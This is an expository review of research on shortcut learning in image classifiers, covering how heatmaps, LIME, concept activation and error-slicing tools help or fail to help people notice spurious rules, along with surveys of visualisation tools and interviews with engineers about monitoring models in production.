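SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups, found the horse watermark when about a fifth of the images had it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) used it under harsher conditions, with few training images and a planted feature that agreed with the label in almost all of them. The study mainly compared methods for repairing flawed models. Many of these methods require someone to mark which images contain the spurious feature, so the study ran each of those twice, once with the true markings and once with markings from SpRAy.

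They report that SpRAy struggles when the features are complex or the imbalance is severe. One likely reason for the trouble with imbalance is that SpRAy links each heatmap to several neighbours, about seven when there are 1,000 heatmaps. If only five images go against the correlation between the feature and the label, each has just four others of its kind, so at least three of its links must lead to images that follow the correlation. Such a small group can't form a separate cluster, however distinctive its heatmaps are. Yet a developer needs to find these images to see that the feature and the label don't always occur together.

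The shortage of exceptions also complicates repairs. Delzer and Bender found that they could not reliably tell which version of a repaired model was best when the images used to choose settings included only a handful of exceptions. The most consistently successful repair creates the missing exceptions by adding counterfactual images to the training data.

### Tracing a prediction back to a patch

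*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, October 2025) combines heatmaps with a ranking of training images to show which training images, and which parts of them, influenced a prediction.

They first calculate how training on one image would affect the model's error on another. Let g(a) be the gradient of the error on image a with respect to the model's weights. The influence of a training image on a test image is the cosine of the angle between their gradients,

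S = g(train) · g(test) / (|g(train)| |g(test)|).

A small adjustment that reduces the error on the training image also reduces it on the test image if S is close to 1, but increases it if S is negative. A heatmap drawn on the training image then shows how S changes with each pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ.

In one small case, a model has to learn y = x₁ + x₂ from examples in which x₂ is always zero, except for a single example with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. When the model then makes a prediction for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, everything it has learned about x₂ comes from that one example. Ranking the training examples identifies that example, and the combined method also identifies x₂ as the part that matters.

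With photographs, the heatmap of a training image depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the heatmap highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. At the invented hospital, a developer could start with a healthy patient whom the model had classified as ill and look for the training images that most influenced that error. If the heatmaps kept highlighting the tag on ill patients' images, the developer would see the shortcut and which images the model had learned it from.

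Bacha and George report that their method revealed shortcuts that conventional attribution methods missed, in which the model relied on a patch in the image. They also checked their heatmaps by masking parts of training images and retraining the model, which is a more direct test than judging the heatmaps by appearance. Their examples show that the method can find shortcuts in chosen cases, but they don't measure how often it would lead someone to an unknown flaw. The method relies on gradients, so it would be worth repeating the watermark experiment with it to see whether it too favours conspicuous features.

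### Patterns that predicted the rule

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (July 2025), Victoria Li and colleagues had more success with a different kind of internal evidence. They trained hundreds of small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on an artificial classification task. The networks followed several different rules on unfamiliar data. Using familiar data, the researchers examined each network's attention patterns, which show how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. Networks with hierarchical patterns, in which some parts of the sequence are nested inside others, also tended to follow a hierarchical rule on the unfamiliar data.

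The patterns predicted the rule even when the network still followed it after they were disabled. They were therefore a sign of the rule rather than the mechanism behind it, and a developer who used only the alteration test would have dismissed them. To learn what the patterns indicated, however, the researchers needed many networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar data they could already observe. A hospital could do something similar by training many copies of its model and testing them on labelled images from elsewhere, but those images would also show directly whether its own model fails there.

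## Experiments on whether people notice the problem

Cardozo and colleagues found that a heatmap can contain evidence that a computer can use but people don't see. Even when a coloured patch is obvious, people still have to interpret it and act on it. At the invented hospital, a doctor would have to open an image with a tag, notice that the tag is coloured, conclude that the model relies on tags in general, realise that other wards use tags differently, and then hold back a model with a test score of 90%. If she had an independent 80% chance of completing each step, she would complete all five about a third of the time.

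Researchers have to test people to find out how often they notice a flawed rule. Random assignment to different displays ensures that the groups differ in skill and suspicion only by chance. One group should see no explanations, because some people will spot the flaw from the raw predictions alone. Researchers should not tell participants what to look for, because a developer whose model has learned an unknown shortcut gets no hint either.

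An experiment should also include sound models, to measure how often people wrongly reject them. Suppose people using heatmaps reject 90% of flawed models but also 80% of sound ones. If one model in ten is flawed, they reject 9 flawed and 72 sound models out of every hundred. One in nine rejected models is then flawed, compared with one in ten of all models.

### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction of any model without looking inside it. For a photograph, it works as follows:

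1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and record the model's output for each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the outputs, in which each visible patch adds a fixed amount and only a few patches count.
5. Show the patches with the largest positive amounts.

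If f(z) is the original model's output for copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's output, step 4 minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D(x, z) is the distance between the copy z and the original photograph x, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If a model gives "wolf" a probability of 1 whenever the snow is visible and 0 whenever it is grey, the snow gets an amount of 1 and every other patch gets 0. LIME works poorly for features that have no location. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of patches can explain why a model calls sepia photographs "retro".

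The best-known test of LIME used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and asked again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student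 had named snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Thirteen more students naming snow is too many to put down to chance, but the explanations may not account for the whole increase. No control group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so we can't tell how many students would have thought of snow on a second look, after a question about how the classifier worked had prompted them to think about it. The pictures also contained strong clues, since the classifier's answer matched the background in all ten but the animal in only eight, and 12 students had worked this out unaided. Since everyone judged the same bad classifier, the fall in trust could also partly reflect general suspicion.

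Another experiment in the same paper avoids the last problem by having people choose between two models. Both sorted messages from an online discussion collection into "Christianity" and "atheism". One was trained on the raw messages, 22% of which contained the header word "Posting", almost always in the atheism class. It scored 94.0% on held-back messages but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. The other was trained on messages with many of these accidental clues removed, and it scored 88.6% on the held-back messages and 69.0% on the web pages.

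Crowd workers without machine learning expertise saw six messages with each classifier's most important words highlighted, then chose the classifier they expected to do best in the real world. They were good at picking the right one, while a developer relying on the test score would have picked the wrong one. They did best when LIME chose the words and a program chose six messages that covered as many important words as possible. This experiment also had no group without explanations, but someone who was suspicious of everything would have been right only half the time.

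Workers could also repair the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes and raised accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw. The task was easier because anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

### Would you release this model?

Adebayo and colleagues, who planted the hospital tags in X-rays of hands, also ran a study with 200 people that comes closer to a developer's situation. Participants looked at a model that classified dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some models were normal and others relied on a planted feature. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. They compared three kinds of explanation with a control that showed only predictions.

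One of the three was TCAV, a form of concept activation. Given a user's example images of a concept such as a tag, a linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal activations for these images from its activations for other images, and the classifier's weights form a direction v. The sensitivity of a class score f to the concept is then

∇f(a) · v,

where a is the network's activation for an image. A positive value means that a small step in the direction of "tag" raises the score for that class. The table shows the median ratings.

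| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the displays led to a clear rejection of the flawed model. Its median rating was 3 with heatmaps and with concept activation, compared with 4 in the control condition, but 3 is the middle of the scale. A developer with no strong opinion might well release a model that had a good test score.

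When participants were warned, concept activation was the only method that brought the median rating of the flawed model below the midpoint of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues say it succeeded only with visible signals such as a tag or stripes, though the published medians combine all the planted features. Concept activation may have helped because it names its features, and reading the word "tag" next to a score is easier than interpreting a coloured smudge. But the tag gets a score only if someone has thought to test for it.

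The warning may have made these people stricter without making them better at spotting the flawed model. With concept activation, it lowered the median rating by one point for both the flawed and the normal model, so the gap between them stayed the same. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse. Among people who had a warning but no explanations, the flawed model got a better rating than the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

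### Guessing what a biased classifier will answer

Someone who understands a model's rule should be able to predict its answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this idea in experiments with 1,150 crowd workers. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the classifier's answers and then guessed its answers for seven new images. Only the studied images came with heatmaps, so the heatmaps couldn't give away the answers for the new ones.

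For each task, the researchers compared eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps from different attribution methods, and one saw no heatmaps. The last group saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the classifier. This group controls for the possibility that people might do better simply because they pay more attention to images with coloured maps next to them.

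The tasks used a new version of the husky and wolf problem, two plant families that even a careful layperson can't tell apart by leaf shape, and two fox species that a standard network often confused. The table gives the average share of correct guesses over the three rounds for six of the eight groups, calculated from the published scores.

| Heatmaps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
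|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image to see what changes all clearly helped with the biased husky classifier. This is better evidence than the original study's, because separate groups saw the different displays. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves, but none of the methods helped with the foxes.

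Colin and colleagues suspect that the foxes were hard because a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not which features of those parts. If the heatmap highlights the ears in both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network uses their length, shape or colour. Their finding that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike supports this. With only three tasks, however, other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), concludes that heatmaps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones.

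Researchers often judge heatmaps by how much a model's score drops when they remove the pixels marked as important. This measure didn't predict which heatmaps helped people. Some of the methods that did best on it were among the least useful in the husky and leaf tasks.

The husky result probably overstates how easily people would find such a bias in ordinary test data. The researchers chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which prevented participants from using their own knowledge of animals to work out the answer. At the invented hospital, the tag rule is wrong on only 10% of the test images, so a viewer who believed that the model recognised the disease would seldom see evidence to the contrary.

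### Describing where a model fails

Many tools group a model's errors and leave the user to work out what the images in each group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's descriptions of such groups are correct. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and planted no flaws in it. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, then looked for slices, or groups of images, on which the network made many errors. For comparison, the researchers made groups of randomly chosen errors.

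Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, with up to 20 images in each, and described a kind of photograph on which they thought the network did badly. They didn't know which algorithm had produced which group. To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers found new photographs that matched it and calculated

gap = accuracy on photographs of the object − accuracy on photographs that match the description.

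They counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They couldn't find at least 15 matching photographs for 44 of the 180 descriptions, which left 136.

| How the images were grouped | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a team that acted on a wrong description would collect new photographs to fix a weakness that didn't exist.

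Students couldn't tell from a group's appearance whether their description was right. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Suppose a network misses the broccoli in 30% of all photographs that contain it, and also in 30% of those that include pizza. An algorithm that looks for errors can fill the screen with 20 pizza photographs in which the network missed the broccoli. The viewer sees a perfect pattern, but not the many pizza photographs in which the network found the broccoli.

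Different people also saw different patterns. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, all three disagreed. One student wanted to retrieve other images from the dataset to check how good a description was. Johnson and colleagues suggest also showing users examples that contradict their idea, to help them reject a wrong one sooner.

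### More charts, more trust

Displays can also make people less critical. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts Black male law graduates will fail the bar exam and all other law graduates will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time because most candidates pass, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time.

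The researchers randomly divided 83 crowd workers into three groups. All of them saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. The first group saw nothing more. The second also saw the model's accuracy statistics, and the third saw those statistics, charts of each candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed the rule. For example, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results but left out the model's predictions, which would have shown that it predicted every Black man would fail.

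| | Least information | Accuracy statistics added | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on a trust scale | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Agreement that the model is fair with respect to race (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People who saw everything agreed with the model's predictions 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in their comments, a larger share than in either other group. Nobody described the rule correctly. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of gender bias, general bias or general ethics.

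Correll and colleagues deliberately left out measures that would have shown the model was discriminatory, such as the importance of each feature. Their experiment therefore shows that irrelevant detail can persuade people, but not whether an honest display would have warned them. They also had no fair model for comparison. The same charts might raise trust in a fair model just as much, which would mean that they make people less critical of models in general.

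This effect matters for the other tools too. Adding heatmaps, histograms and rule lists to a report might help the few people who study them closely find a shortcut, while reassuring everyone else.

### What doctors add

Most of these participants were students or crowd workers. There is little good evidence about experts such as radiologists, who might notice at once that a highlighted area has no medical meaning. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

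In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's predictions, then with predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps. The second gain is about seven more correct readings out of 875 and was not statistically significant. Practice could also explain it, because the heatmaps always came last. The study measured how well the surgeons read scans, which is a different skill from recognising that a model has learned the wrong rule.

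The most rigorous study in the review randomly assigned 118 people to explanations from LIME, from layer-wise relevance propagation, or from generated counterfactual images. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, and higher trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

Medical training doesn't necessarily protect people from a biased model. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without advice, but when a biased model recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the model only flagged a risk without recommending an action, their decisions stayed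 unbiased. The experiment tested the wording of advice, not heatmaps, but it suggests that clinicians will not always notice bias in a model they work with.

### Why the results differ

The studies asked people to do different things and compared them with different alternatives:

| Study | Comparison without explanations | Sound model for the same task | What participants had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
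| Ribeiro and colleagues, huskies and wolves | The same people, earlier | No | Say whether they trusted the classifier and how it worked |
| Adebayo and colleagues | A control condition | Yes | Rate the model for deployment |
| Colin and colleagues | A separate group | No | Guess the classifier's answers |
| Johnson and colleagues | Groups of random errors | No | Describe where the network does badly |
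| Correll and colleagues | A group with very little information | No | Predict exam results, then rate the model |

It is easier to say how a classifier works than to reject it. After seeing the explanations, 25 of Ribeiro's 27 students named snow and 3 still trusted the classifier, so at least one student named snow and trusted it anyway. In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, a participant could guess every answer correctly from the snow without considering whether a classifier should rely on it. Only the deployment ratings test whether people who look at a display go on to hold back the model, and they gave the least encouraging results.

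Warnings also vary, and some give participants the answer. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) tells participants the story of the wolves and the snow in its instructions, then asks them to mark concepts that look irrelevant. That is a reasonable way to test a repair method, but it can't show whether people would have suspected a problem on their own. Students of machine learning may not even need the warning, because the story is so well known that Delzer and Bender still list it as a popular example in 2026. A new experiment should therefore use a flaw that participants can't have read about. A general warning doesn't guarantee success either. The students who used ESCAPE knew they were looking for systematic errors but found only 40% of the planted associations.

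Whether people notice the problem also depends on the kind of feature. Snow is easy to notice because it fills much of a picture and has a name. *Mask of Truth* describes a similarly easy case in chest X-rays, where heatmaps for a model that detects enlarged hearts highlighted pacemakers. A doctor can see immediately why pacemakers and enlarged hearts go together. On X-rays with the heart removed, however, the heatmaps highlighted areas near the edge of the image for no apparent reason. Noise from a particular scanner might not show up in a heatmap at all, because it has no location.

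But people can also miss an obvious pattern. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports a study in which laypeople looked at training images for a system that recognises emotions. According to Penn State, every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black, yet most participants didn't notice unless they belonged to the negatively portrayed group. They relied on the system's performance to judge whether it was biased. This suggests that browsing training data is an unreliable way to find a shortcut, since real associations are seldom so complete.

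The same study suggests that relevant expertise depends partly on what a person has reason to notice. Crowd workers could reject the word "Posting" because they knew enough about religion, and Black participants had more reason than others to notice who was unhappy in the pictures. Machine-learning experience, a different kind of expertise, helps people understand that a good test score can mislead, but it doesn't help them recognize which marks on an X-ray are medically irrelevant. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the field, but the study doesn't report separate medians for these groups.

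For hospitals, the most useful experiment would give radiologists a mix of sound and flawed models, with or without heatmaps, and ask which ones they would use on patients. It would have to be fairly large. If each radiologist judged one flawed model, and heatmaps raised the share who rejected it from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 95 radiologists in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many students or crowd workers is much easier.

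## Surveys of published tools and of working practice

Researchers have tested only a few of the many model-inspection tools in controlled experiments with people. For most of the others, the main evidence is what their makers reported when publishing them. Reviews of these publications show how thoroughly the makers tested their tools, and interviews with engineers give some idea of whether people look for flaws this way at work.

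### Fifty-two papers under review

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined research on visualisation for machine learning, a field that builds interactive displays to help people understand and improve models. They took 259 papers from an earlier survey and found 155 more by keyword search. From these 414 they kept the papers that presented an interactive display, explained which modelling task the display supports, stated design goals and included an evaluation. That left 76, of which they analysed 52, including the paper on RuleMatrix, a tool that imitates a neural network with a list of rules.

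Both researchers first read the same five papers and agreed on what to record. They then divided up the full set, spent two to three hours on each paper and met weekly to discuss their findings. This meant that most papers had only one reader. The review gives no measure of how often the two would have agreed, so the exact counts may be slightly off.

In 25 of the papers, the display was mainly for interpreting and assessing a model, and in 15 it was for finding and fixing errors. Only two papers concentrated on examining and preparing data. The insights that the makers described included:

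- what a model had learned, such as whether the surface of the water contributes to the answer "boat house";
- where errors come from, such as a clothing dataset in which "knitwear" and "sweater" were heavily mixed;
- whether a model works as intended, such as by telling black bears from brown bears by colour;
- what to change next, such as which features to leave out or which layer of a network to remove.

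The bear example shows how easily an insight can be mistaken for a confirmation. Colour is a plausible rule that a person might also use, but many American black bears have brown fur.

Forty of the 52 teams consulted experts about what their tool should do. Twenty-six papers involved machine-learning experts, but only five of those also involved experts in the subject of the data. The expert groups ranged from 2 to 20 people, and in three papers the authors served as their own experts. According to Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), the people who tested a tool had often helped design it.

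Most teams used well-known public datasets. Nine papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and six used MNIST (handwritten digits). Makers often tested a tool by checking that it revealed patterns already known, although familiar data can also contain patterns nobody had noticed, such as the copyright mark on the horse photographs.

### From an insight to a better model

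All 52 papers included a case study, which tells how a real or imagined user looked at the display and reached a conclusion. Thirty-four also collected users' opinions, and eight measured how well people performed with the tool. Subramonyam and Hullman recorded what happened after the insight:

| What followed | Papers |
|---|---|
| An expert changed the data, the model or its training | 15 |
| Only the makers did so, in a case study of their own | 12 |
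| Someone suggested a change but nobody made it | 15 |
| No action described | 10 |

In 19 of the 52 papers, the makers reported how a change affected the model, usually its accuracy. Readers of the other 33 have to trust that the insight was correct and useful. They have reason for doubt, since more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong even in the best condition of the slice experiment by Johnson and colleagues.

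Even the 19 reports may measure the wrong thing for someone looking for shortcuts. If a display helped the doctors at the invented hospital replace the tag rule with the sign rule, accuracy on the test set would fall from 90% to 85%, and the tool would seem harmful. Only labelled data from a place with different tagging habits would show the benefit, and the review doesn't count how many of the 19 teams used data from a different source.

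### Overfitted conclusions

Subramonyam and Hullman accuse the field of overfitting its conclusions to a few cases, as a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it fails on others. A team develops a tool with a few experts, tries it on a familiar dataset, asks the same experts whether it helps, and then recommends it for models and users in general. The case study proves that the tool can help at least once, but to show that it helps on average, the team would have to try it on many more cases and compare the results with what experts achieve without it.

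Toolmakers also seldom report how long they searched for a good example. Suppose a tool is useful on one dataset in ten. If its makers try ten datasets, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one on which it works, and they can write their paper about that one alone. The developers of LSTMVis, a tool for looking inside networks that process text, were an exception, explaining that they had explored many possible uses before choosing the ones they described.

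Expert users in one of the 52 papers were more cautious than the makers. They disapproved of interpreting a model through rules extracted afterwards, because such rules might fit only the data at hand. The paper described collecting new data as a way to avoid this.

Still, it helps to ask a few experts first. A display that nobody needs or understands isn't worth a controlled experiment, and a handful of people can reveal that with little effort. If 40% of users would misread a chart, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five testers will too. Experts can also point out things the makers would never have thought to measure. For example, an epidemiologist noticed that a COVID-19 model had no information about whether cases were rising.

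A few experts can identify a bad design fairly reliably, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good. If a tool works for only 55% of experts, there is still about a one in twenty chance that all five testers will succeed, even if they are a random sample rather than friends of the project.

Subramonyam and Hullman accept small studies but object when researchers draw general conclusions from them. They compare many of the papers to design studies, in which researchers build a display for one group's real problem and reflect on what they learned, and they concede that it may be too early to demand results that hold everywhere. They recommend that toolmakers report a model's performance before and after each change, how long people needed to learn the tool, where users got confused, and how much effort it took to find the published examples. Reporting these would take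 little effort, and the list of confusions would probably be the most useful to anyone thinking of adopting a tool.

### Hundreds of tools, mostly for the end of the process

The 52 papers are a small part of the literature. *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2023) catalogues 542 visualisation techniques in an online browser, up from 200 in 2020, with collection ending in September 2023. The catalogue covers all techniques meant to increase trust in machine learning, so most of them are not designed to find shortcuts.

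User testing has become more common. About 36% of the techniques had no user evaluation, compared with 51% three years earlier. If the earlier entries kept their classification, only about 27% of the 342 additions had none. Some techniques without user evaluation may have been tested numerically instead. But only 27 of the 542 techniques, or 5%, had a comparative evaluation, which Chatzimparmpas and colleagues attribute to most tools having no suitable counterpart. Subramonyam and Hullman included only papers with some evaluation, so their sample leaves out the least tested work.

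Two-thirds of the techniques in the catalogue display a model's output, while 22% deal with its input data. Only 8% address the reliability of the data's source, and 4% address how people collected the data, the step that introduced the hospital tag.

A newer review, *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), found a similar imbalance. Among 118 papers on tools for steering a model's development, 95 displayed information from the evaluation stage but only 33 from data preparation. The most common action was adjusting settings such as the learning rate (39 papers), and only 20 papers had users edit the data. The review argues that the field does more to help users diagnose symptoms than treat causes. The problem is a little worse for shortcuts, since a shortcut with a good test score may produce no symptoms at the evaluation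 stage.

The same review reports that in 27.2% of cases, people gained understanding from the display but never used it to modify the model. Subramonyam and Hullman had earlier found that more than 60% of the papers they surveyed gave no concrete evidence of an effect. A team can change a model without measuring whether the change helped, so the second figure would be higher even for the same papers, and the difference doesn't show that the field has improved.

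### What engineers say they look at

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers for 45 to 75 minutes each. The engineers were responsible for models in use in fields such as advertising, banking and self-driving cars. The researchers labelled passages of the transcripts by topic. Changes in the data came up in ten interviews, live monitoring in nine, and Jupyter notebooks, which can hold code and plots side by side, in eight. Visualisation isn't among the 20 topics that came up in the most interviews.

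The study can show what engineers consider important, but not how often they draw or look at plots and heatmaps. The interviewers' list of questions doesn't mention either, and an engineer who draws a histogram every morning may not think it worth mentioning.

Several interviewees described looking at cases by hand. At one company, three people met every week to go through a queue of failed predictions, and analysts then collected more data of the same kind. Six engineers tracked down bugs by splitting the data into groups of customers or cases. The study's clearest endorsement of visual inspection came from a manager in the self-driving car industry, who said there was no sure way to know when a model was underperforming. The best approach the manager had seen was to have good raw data and visualisation tools, and to make it very easy to look at specific examples.

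| Stage | What prompts a closer look | What engineers examine | What they may do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Many errors in one part of the validation data | Groups of similar errors | Add recent failures to the validation data and test again |
| Gradual release | Strange outputs, or lower accuracy than before release | Outputs for a small share of users | Filter out bad answers with a hand-written rule |
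| After release | An alert, a complaint or a failed prediction | Failed predictions and groups of customers | Retrain the model or go back to an older one |

Nearly all of these prompts are failures that somebody has already noticed. Before release, the tag rule at the invented hospital would give an engineer little reason to look further, because it has the best score. Gradual release, which ten of the 18 described, could catch the rule, because a few dozen labelled cases would show the drop in accuracy. But those labels can be slow to arrive. An engineer in finance said that feedback took at least two weeks and complained that "nobody is solving the label lag problem". Engineers who work on recommendations get feedback sooner, because they can see whether a user clicks.

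Nine engineers described continuous, automatic checks on features and predictions, including limits on values, the share of missing entries, and distances between old and current distributions. With so many checks, some will always raise an alert, and one engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Checks on single features would also miss the change in the hospital tag.

Engineers worried little about gradual changes in the data because they retrained their models often, at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months. None reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. Retraining can remove a shortcut without anyone noticing it, since relying on a tag no longer improves predictions once the tag stops correlating with illness in the new data. But retraining doesn't help while the correlation persists, and it can come too late. If a model sent pneumonia patients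 with asthma home, retraining would correct the error only after patients had died.

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) give a later account of the same interviews in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. They had expected the release of models to be fairly automatic, but engineers reviewed results and approved each stage by hand. A display of a model's rules would fit well into these reviews, but it would compete for the attention of people who already struggle with too many alerts.

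### Newer interviews

More recent studies report similar practices. The engineers in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) used commercial dashboards such as Weights & Biases to follow a model's behaviour and visualise errors, but many still relied on manual inspection. Some preferred print statements, logs and small tests. One had written scripts that put the details of every failure into a table, and another asked ChatGPT to write the code for an investigation and then refined it. Such code can also draw plots, so counting the visualisation products people use will miss some of their visual inspection.

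*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes teams that see their data change but can't reliably tell why, or whether it matters, because the labels come late. It cites a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or custom-built ones. This figure groups a bank that has an elaborate in-house system with a team that checks nothing, so it is better evidence of the market for commercial monitoring tools than of how carefully people watch their models.

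*VibE* (2025), which presents a tool for analysing the errors of image models in subgroups, found no systematic analysis of how people debug models in practice, so it included interviews with model developers. None of the studies described here gives a usable estimate of how often people inspect models visually.

### What nobody has watched, and whom nobody has asked

Most of this evidence about practice comes from what people say they do. Shankar and colleagues interviewed engineers over video and didn't watch them work. They call the interviews ethnographic, which refers to the style of questioning. *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* (2026) is based on remote interviews with nine people recruited through emails and professional contacts, and it doesn't estimate how common any habit is. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how teams turn prototypes into products, is based on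 interviews with 13 practitioners, all in Europe.

People's accounts could overstate or understate how much visual inspection they do. An engineer may describe a weekly review that the team sometimes skips, and may forget a quick look at twenty images that settled a question. Saved notebooks would be a better source for some of this, because they often keep the plots that people drew. A researcher could use them to count how many teams plotted new data against training data before a release, and how many did so only after something had gone wrong.

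The samples also leave out many of the people the tools are meant for. In the catalogue by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 78% of the techniques are for practitioners or subject experts, and only 21% are for model developers. The participants in the studies of practice, by contrast, are mostly people who build or maintain software. The largest of the newer studies, *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), surveyed 91 machine-learning practitioners in 11 countries.

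Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers, 16 of them in the United States. None listed medical imaging as their field; the closest was one who worked in bioinformatics. The study also excluded people who fit a model once to answer a single question, which is how many scientists use machine learning. Much of the research on heatmaps uses X-rays and other scans, but we can't learn from these interviews whether radiologists look at the heatmaps in their software, or whom they would tell if the heatmaps kept highlighting a hospital tag.
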